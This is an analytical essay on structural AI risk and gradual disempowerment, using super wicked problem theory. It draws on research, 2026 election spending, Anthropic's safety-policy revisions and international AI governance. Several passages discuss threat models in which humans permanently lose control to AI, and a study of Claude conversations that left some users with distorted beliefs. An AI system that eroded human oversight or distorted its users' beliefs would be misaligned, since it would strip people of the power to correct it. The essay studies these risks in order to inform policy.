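# Super wicked problems and deliberate policy lock-in as a response to structural AI risk

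## Structural AI risk and the idea of a super wicked problem

Structural AI risk is risk that arises from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from any single accident or misuse. A super wicked problem is a policy problem with four features: time is running out, the people causing it are also trying to solve it, no central authority has control over it, and governments irrationally discount its future harms. The policy scholars Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld coined the term "super wicked problem" to describe climate change. They proposed starting with small policies that later governments will find hard to undo and that will win supporters and spread.

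The ideas of structural AI risk and super wicked problems come from separate literatures. Both apply to the worry that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state through many steps that each looked reasonable, and notice only when it is too late to reverse the loss.

### Risk without an accident or a culprit

By 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of a system, for instance to make a fake video for political ends. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a long causal chain. They gave the example of Europe's railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all,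 which on one prominent reading helped to bring on the First World War and widen it. Historians still dispute that reading, but if it is right, the railways contributed to great harm while working as intended.

Their test for a structural risk is whether changing one person's conduct, by deterring the criminal or making the engineer more careful, would reduce the danger by much. If it would not, the cause lies in the situation. They wrote that it may be more useful to ask how an avalanche's slope became so steep than which event set it off.

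AI can change the situation that people act in, and that situation can change how people build AI. For example, if AI helped one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The second effect occurred at Uber, whose self-driving car killed someone in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

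The Uber case also shows a weakness in the concept, because the crash was plainly both an accident and the result of structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues more generally that structural risks overlap with the other two kinds, and that reserving the label for cases where structure matters most leaves the category with vague boundaries. This vagueness matters less for gradual disempowerment, where there may be no accident or culprit to find.

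### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. People exert this influence through work, spending, voting, protest and holding office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions give people roughly what they want for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or striking. The second is that institutions need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

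The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and they lose most of their say over what firms produce. This can happen even if no firm wants it, because a company that keeps humans closely involved in every decision may lose to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes it easier for firms to choose machines over them.

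States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or other outside income. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to fear soldiers refusing orders. The analogy covers only part of the claim, because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and no existing country shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

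The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to carry them, so a belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check on harmful beliefs weakens once AI systems write, pass on and consume much of a culture's material.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the three systems to worsen each other's problems rather than keep each other in check, because influence in one can be used to gain influence in the others, whether or not the result is good for people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to secure favourable laws and attitudes. Well-meant fixes can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income, it replaces the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, which gives it leverage over them.

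The end point could be a rich society whose members live comfortably but decide little or, in the worse version, one in which they cannot afford the land and energy that AI systems use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues list measures that might slow the process, but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They describe the loss of human influence as effectively irreversible, which is a stronger claim than that people will depend on AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such a loss requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this condition, because people often hand decisions to others while keeping the power to change the rules.

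Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios all run one way and leave out the people who fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have already bargained and gone on strike over AI. He also doubts that a single global outcome is likely, because the United States, China and the European Union run their economies so differently.

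Jedlička is right that the scenario is too smooth, but it is less clear that resistance would change the outcome. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods come to depend on AI to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues had already answered the point about differences between countries. If some states hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

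There is little data to settle any of this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. These findings concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues distinguish them from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a low rate in private chats is almost no evidence about who controls a ministry or a market. The user ratings do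 bear on the larger argument. They were more favourable than average for the worrying conversations, so people may not object to this kind of loss while it is happening.

### From wicked to super wicked

A wicked problem is a policy problem with no agreed definition, no final solution and no safe way to learn by trial and error. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the idea in 1973, arguing against colleagues who hoped to plan societies the way engineers plan bridges. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives city plumbing as an example of a problem that is not wicked, because engineers know how to build near-optimal water and sewage systems. Poverty is wicked because people disagree about what it consists of, work on it stops when money or patience runs out, and every attempt affects people's lives in ways that can't be undone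 before the next one. *Ten Hard Problems* argues that some of AI's problems avoid the worst of these difficulties, because people will be able to test a solution once they have one. This is probably not true of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues note that researchers mostly lack an outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves people, so it is hard to see what a test would compare.

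By that definition, however, most policy problems are wicked. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, made this complaint and wanted a narrower class for climate change. They had first proposed one in a paper for a conference in Chicago in early 2007. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus came across the idea through that paper and built on it in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009). The 2012 article, in the same journal that had published Rittel and Webber, explains the four added features at length:

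1. Time is running out. American supporters of universal health care lost in 1993, regrouped and tried again under President Obama. Climate campaigners cannot count on a second attempt, because at some point the damage becomes too great to stop or reverse, and the atmosphere does not compromise.
2. Those who cause the problem also seek to solve it. Every person who worries about climate change has added to it by heating a home or driving a car, so the dispute has no clean division into culprits and victims.
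3. The central authority that could deal with it is weak or missing. No world government exists, and even a strong treaty would leave much of the work to separate industries and levels of government.
4. Policies discount the future irrationally. Governments promise cuts for a later date, and when the date comes near, the short-term costs loom large again and they put the cuts off.

The fourth feature follows partly from the other three, and "irrational" has an unusual meaning here. Economists who study impatience compare a person's choices with a steady discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose value in present decisions. Levin and colleagues set that debate aside and call it irrational that almost no country has policies that match what climate scientists say is necessary. Their definition therefore depends on a scientific benchmark, and nobody has yet produced one for human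 influence.

Levin and colleagues propose policies that start small but set off path dependence, a process in which early steps change which later steps are possible or likely. The aim is for the policies to become harder to reverse, gain support among those they cover and spread to others. They turned this into three questions to ask of any proposal. The theory was not meant only for climate change. Levin and colleagues wrote in 2012 about a class of global environmental problems, and *Managing Pandemics as Super Wicked Problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), by the same four scholars, extended the theory to COVID-19.

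### The first application to AI

Gruetzemacher (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, which he described as the only attempt so far to treat AI policy as a wicked problem. He sorted its problems into three classes. The highest class was policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a general system able to improve itself repeatedly. The middle class contained super wicked problems of narrower AI, such as mass job automation and military AI. The lowest contained ordinary wicked problems, such as algorithmic accountability and automated health care. He then went through the four features for the three problems he thought most serious.

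| Feature | AGI policy | Job automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most experts in a survey expected AGI within 100 years | 47% of US jobs at high risk over two decades | The US military already used autonomous drones and was spending billions a year on such weapons |
| Those who cause it also seek to solve it | Part of what customers spend helps firms to make money from AI | Regulation would only hurt national economies | States want the mature technology before they accept limits |
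| No central authority | No intergovernmental body for safe AGI | No intergovernmental body for the effects of mass automation | No dedicated body, though states were discussing the subject at a UN weapons convention |
| Irrational discounting | Steps towards AGI improve life, so people will not wait | Consumers and politicians go by short-term benefits | Policymakers prefer strategic benefits to long-term utility |

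Each cell represents a sentence or two of argument in the original. The argument about central authority is convincing for when it was written, but the one about time is not. Levin and colleagues' time criterion requires a point after which repair becomes impossible, and a forecast that some technology will arrive within a century does not establish one. Neither does a count of jobs at risk, since governments can still help workers after they are displaced.

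Gruetzemacher's more original point is that the problems make one another worse, so no one can deal with them one at a time. Mass unemployment could bring to power a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI safety, and tiny military drones could spy on AGI projects or sabotage them. He also wrote that everyone gains from cooperation on climate change, while some do not gain from cooperation on AI. He overstates the case for climate, since the owners of coal mines stand to lose a good deal. But the worry about AI is sound, because a state or company that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off.

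He did not consider the slow loss of human influence. He treats automation as a source of unemployment and political upheaval, and AGI as a single transforming technology, so neither category covers a prosperous, orderly society in which people gradually stop mattering. He said path dependence could be constructive, and he warned that small policies can have effects at higher levels. Yet his practical proposals concern communication, chiefly a digital platform where everyone with a stake could map out the arguments together, and he designed no policy that would be hard to reverse.

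Some later work comes closer to joining the two subjects. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy, which closely resembles the fourth feature, as the main route by which people lose influence. It proposes a causal chain in which human deliberation comes to look slow and costly, institutions delegate more, and people lose the skill to contest the results. This is a conjecture about a future government, and it centres on only one of the four features.

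Does structural AI risk, and gradual disempowerment in particular, have all four features of a super wicked problem? And would policy lock-in work against it, given that a lasting policy needs supporters with some political influence, which people stand to lose?

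## Is time running out to act on structural AI risk?

Levin and colleagues argue that time is running out on climate change because nature is the "final arbiter" of policy, and the losers of a political fight may not get a second attempt. Their criterion conflates two effects of delay. Harm may grow with each year of waiting, or it may pass a point after which no later effort can undo it. They cite a 2006 estimate that humanity had roughly ten years to bring emissions to a peak. Emissions were still rising when that decade ended, but cutting them remained worthwhile because every further tonne adds to the damage. Poverty and bad schools also get worse with neglect, so the point of no return, rather than growing harm, must be what sets super wicked problems apart.

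AI has no obvious counterpart to the atmosphere. But three things are changing that could each close off the option of acting later:

- Capability is what AI systems can do.
- Adoption is how much work, and how many decisions, people hand to them.
- Political power here means the power of those who gain from adoption. They include AI companies and their investors and, in time, any organisation that can no longer operate without AI.

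Capability, adoption and political power change at different speeds. Capability sets the earliest date at which AI could replace people in a role, but it does not determine whether anyone makes the switch. Jedlička, borrowing from the historian Alex Roland, describes a technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. Adoption shows how many people have made the switch. Political power affects whether they can reverse it, so that is where a point of no return is most likely.

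### Capability is far ahead of adoption

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI researchers were more accurate but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

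| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
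| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd is partly evaluating his own work, and most of these measures are tests with checkable answers, unlike running a ministry. Still, the errors about capability are large, and they all underestimate progress. A government that had planned around expert opinion in 2024 would have had far less time than it thought.

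Adoption also exceeded its forecast, but from a very low base. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The US Census Bureau has the longest series on business use of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, rising to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the older and newer figures are not comparable. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Use is higher among larger firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*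 (Willison, 2026). Willison also notes that the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may again make new figures hard to compare with older ones.

Use is a poor measure of lost influence, however. A shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle its claims. When the Bureau asked businesses over the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between growth and cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found much wider use, at 69% of firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their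 firms by 0.7% over the next three.

These answers do not cover jobs lost at competitors or show who makes the decisions inside a firm. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have already lost much of their economic influence.

The gap between capability and adoption gives governments time, though perhaps less than it seems. AI systems can already do far more than most businesses use them for, so adoption could speed up sharply without further technical progress.

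### Callander's race between regulators and industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains how governments could waste that time. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, sets out his model in words, without equations or estimates. It has four steps:

1. Regulators can learn a little about a technology in the laboratory, but they learn most about its effects on society by watching people use it.
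2. People use it widely only if the industry grows, so knowledge of the harms arrives along with growth.
3. As the industry grows, it gains political power.
4. The industry uses that power to shape the rules in its own favour. By the time a regulator knows the right rule, she may be unable to impose it.

A regulator can easily handle a familiar technology by imposing the right rule while the industry is still weak, but with AI she would have to act before knowing what the rule should be. Other economists had asked whether regulators can discover harms before they occur. Callander asks whether regulators will still have the power to respond. He builds on the work of Joshua Gans, who studied one case in which society can reverse the adoption of AI and another in which it cannot. Callander treats reversibility as a matter of degree, declining as the industry grows.

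Slowing the industry down would therefore not be enough, since regulators would also learn more slowly. They need ways to learn that strengthen the industry less.

The third step is the least secure. Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, holds that politicians respond more to organised groups, whose support depends on an issue, than to general opinion. But a company's size in the market does not translate directly into influence, because money is only one of the four ingredients he lists. The others are the number of votes in the industry and connected businesses, whether those votes are in places where they count, and the public's sympathy, and a rich industry can lack all three.

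Politics can also lock in a technical approach. The first companies in a market are usually the first to acquire political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technology when a rival with a better approach threatens to overtake them. Newcomers expect this and copy the incumbents' approach, so the industry may never explore the alternatives. Callander regards this as worse than ordinary technological lock-in, where a company keeps using a method because it has become good at it through practice. That skill brings some benefit, while lock-in through lobbying brings society none. He offers no evidence that this has happened in AI, and companies could resemble one another because the same method works for all of them.

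Callander proposes two remedies. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to turn its economic power into political power. A minority in the US Senate can use the filibuster to block most bills, which would help protect such an agency from a hostile majority. He suggests that finance might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. A more modest version would give one existing agency clear authority over AI, so that companies could not choose the friendliest regulator.

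He acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency. Another difficulty is that the filibuster, which makes an agency hard to abolish, also makes it hard to create, and hard to strengthen once its staff have learned what they need.

The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no part of it holds all four ingredients of influence. Regulators could, for example, separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that a divided industry would lobby against itself, and that rivals would then reveal what they know about the technology's harms. But he and H. Li found that regulators have trouble getting AI firms to disclose such information, and more trouble when the market is more competitive. The remedy therefore depends on political rivalry making firms disclose more, even though market competition has the opposite effect.

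### What the AI industry's money bought in 2026

The US midterm elections were an early test of the third step. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the vote, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors.

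AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

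The industry then became cautious. Shortly before the general election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's largest bet in such a race was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

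Callander had pointed to the cryptocurrency industry as an alarming precedent because it was the largest political contributor of the 2024 elections. In 2026 it spent more than $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown won anyway, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

These defeats are limited evidence of public opposition to the industry, because Democrats won control of Congress and many of the losing candidates it supported were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres, but the ballot measures are clearer evidence of what voters think. They suggest that the industry has plenty of money and very little public sympathy, a combination that Callander's list of ingredients allows for.

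Lobbying attracts less attention from voters, and it is growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). If Callander and Olson are right about whom politicians listen to, the industry should have more success influencing the details of bills that few voters follow than influencing a Senate race.

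In Callander's model, regulators learn about an industry's harms as it grows. But the AI industry is already a major political donor, partly because investors are paying for growth they expect later, while three-quarters of American businesses still do not use AI. The industry's political power could mature before regulators have seen much of how the technology affects society.

### Jedlička's case for resistance

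The elections are also relevant to Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out the people who fight back. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over may likewise provoke opposition strong enough to redirect or stop it, well before the technology could do what people fear. He calls this turning point a "social singularity".

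He adds that the workers at risk this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value.

The 2026 results support him on one point, since voters reacted while nearly all businesses were still reporting no effect on jobs. Scenarios in which society offers no opposition now look less realistic.

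Yet business use of AI kept rising through the same months of public anger. Residents can see a data centre and vote on it, but they get no vote on whether an insurer automates its claims department or a ministry buys software to rank applications. Votes against data centres may make computing scarcer and more expensive, but they do not put people back in charge of decisions. Jedlička also leaves open when resistance would succeed. He calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic and leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the loss of influence is inevitable, but he does not estimate how likely people are to reverse it.

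### What would make the loss irreversible

Much of what people could lose to AI would be hard but not impossible to recover. A firm can rehire staff, although it may fall behind its rivals in the meantime. Officials who have forgotten how to assess a claim can learn again if somebody still knows how. Even technical standards can be replaced. Jedlička notes that American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and that a single standard replaced them after the Union's victory.

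All these repairs need someone with the power to order and pay for them. A loss becomes irreversible when it also removes that power. The American health care reformers could try again after 1993 because they still had what they needed. For AI, time would run out when the losers could no longer regroup.

People have several ways to regain lost influence, and when one fails they can turn to another. Workers who have lost their bargaining power can still vote to tax the companies that replaced them. Citizens whose votes no longer count can still strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could weaken all of these together, because each works only while somebody needs human cooperation. If people lost all of them, the loss could be permanent.

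By this standard the United States has not reached the point of no return. Its elections still remove people from office against the wishes of very rich donors, and its employers still need their workers. Climate scientists could put a rough date on their limit in 2006, but nobody has a comparable estimate of when people will lose their influence. The first feature of a super wicked problem fits AI less securely than climate change, because for AI it rests on an argument about power rather than a measured limit.

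Jedlička accepts that the worst case is possible. He warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias, and that people could permanently lose control to AI systems more intelligent than they are. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time until unrest suddenly breaks out. If the authorities suppress it, he writes, that could delay change for decades or set a society's path permanently. Much would depend on timing, because a revolt has better prospects while the government still needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers than after it has replaced them.

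## Developers who cause the problem, and the lack of a central authority

People can recover lost influence only while institutions still need them, so somebody would have to act during that period. The second and third features of a super wicked problem make it harder to say who, because the people best placed to act are also causing the problem and no authority above them can make them stop.

### Millions of users and a few developers

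Levin and colleagues meant the second feature literally, because climate campaigners heat homes and drive cars too. According to the figures they cite, homes produced about 17% of US carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles another 20%.

Gradual disempowerment has the same kind of causes. An office worker lets a chatbot write her reports, an insurer automates its claims, and a ministry buys software to rank applications. None of them means to reduce human influence, and stopping any one of them would make almost no difference. Governments that might regulate this automation are also adopting it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and hosted technology executives to sign an AI safety accord.

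A few companies also contribute to AI risk on a much larger scale than individuals do, and they have no real counterpart in Levin and colleagues' account. Companies such as Google and OpenAI build the leading models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the computing power (Chatham House, 2026). Unlike a single driver, whose car has no measurable effect on the climate, one of these companies can change what AI is able to do everywhere.

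Some developers say they build AI partly to make it safer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the clearest case. According to Basu, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can lead its rivals to become safer. He asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that its safety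 standard is far too low to justify the trade-off.

### Whether a short list of developers makes AI easier to govern

On one view, AI should be easier to govern than the climate because governments have fewer actors to reach. A government that wants to cut emissions from heating has to reach millions of boilers, but it can reach the main American AI developers in a single meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the September accord, and their leaders sat around one table. Chips offer another point of control because so few companies make advanced ones.

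But companies that are few enough to regulate easily are also few enough to organise, and they already spend heavily on politics. They also know far more than their regulators. Chatham House notes that agencies mostly lack the computing power to test the leading models, so they depend on what developers report or the access they choose to give. Central control is also dangerous in itself, because a government that took charge of chips and models to prevent misuse would acquire much of the power that citizens stand to lose.

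The more basic difficulty is that developers control what models can do, but people lose influence when those models are adopted. Having few developers helps with dangers that come from a new model, such as help with making a biological weapon, because a few companies decide whether to release it. It helps much less with gradual disempowerment, because businesses could go on handing over decisions for years using models already on sale, even if nobody trained another. Millions of employers and officials make that choice, just as millions of households choose how to heat their homes. The second feature therefore fits gradual disempowerment about as well as it fits climate change, but it fits the dangers of new models less well, because a few identifiable companies are their main cause.

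### How a frontier safety framework works

Levin and colleagues want societies to find ways to "constrain our future selves". AI developers have tried something similar with frontier safety frameworks, which are written promises about what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. A strict framework has four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with modest resources and expertise to make a biological weapon. This is the threshold.
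2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must introduce the safeguards it promised, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model.
4. If it cannot provide the safeguards, it holds the model back.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

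Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons and the automation of AI research, but not the share of a country's work or decisions that people have handed to AI. Even a company that kept every promise could therefore contribute to gradual disempowerment.

### How the promises changed

By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy. The table lists the changes that most affected the company's commitments.

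| Date | Change | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Avoids rushed tests of lower quality |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Public goals and regular risk reports replace the promise to pause | Unclear thresholds, little government action, and safeguards that one company could not provide alone |
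| April 2026 | The text confirms that the company is free to pause if it chooses | Readers had found the wording unclear |

The February 2026 rewrite was by far the largest change. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a slower laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

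Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clear, but policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had found that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost reported that Anthropic gave the press a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

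Other developers had already said that their promises could depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change.

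### What a promise is worth when its maker can rewrite it

The promises did have effects. Anthropic says it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with its own policy, and it began applying the stricter safeguards in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A company covered by such a law can still rewrite its framework but must have one.

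The promise to pause fared worse. Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where safeguards would have been hardest to provide and a pause most likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to admit this than to break them quietly later. Outsiders learned that the policy constrained Anthropic while compliance was manageable, but not what the company would do once compliance became much harder, which was the situation the promise was mainly meant to cover.

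Still, Anthropic's reasons have some merit. If one of five leading developers pauses and the other four carry on, the danger falls only a little, while the company that paused loses customers, staff and some of its influence over the rules. All five might prefer that everyone pause, yet none would want to pause alone. A company in this position needs somebody who can bind its rivals. The lack of a central authority therefore explains much of why promises by the developers who cause the problem are weak.

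Then, in November 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said he might extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had made no promise that obliged it to delay. Its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A short delay may harm a developer less than the example of the five companies suggests. But investors' reaction to a six-week delay is poor evidence of how they would react to a year-long one, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build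 it first. He wants governments to set the pace by law.

### Authority between states

Chatham House describes international cooperation on AI as close to impossible at present, largely because of the United States and China. The US is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Each country also hopes that advanced AI will give it a strategic advantage the other could not match. Smaller countries are less willing to regulate because they worry about losing access to the technology. The United Nations works by consensus, so its agreements tend towards whatever its least willing members will accept.

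The two governments have talked more since September 2026 than this account suggests. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

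After a further meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement matters more for human influence than the incident channel does, because soldiers who can refuse an order are one of the last checks on a government. But an army could arguably comply by having a single officer approve whatever the machine recommends, and neither state could easily check what the other was doing.

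Britain has proposed something broader. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, listed four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
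- Developers report incidents quickly and are open about the risks with governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards for discussion. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The compact therefore calls for states to guarantee a degree of control that the government's own experts do not yet know how to achieve.

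Burnham wants humans to "always retain control over AI systems", but that alone would not preserve human influence. A perfectly obedient system can still replace the clerks and soldiers whose cooperation a government used to need, leaving only a few humans in control of AI. Burnham came closer to the larger problem when he said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but none of the four aims would ensure that they do.

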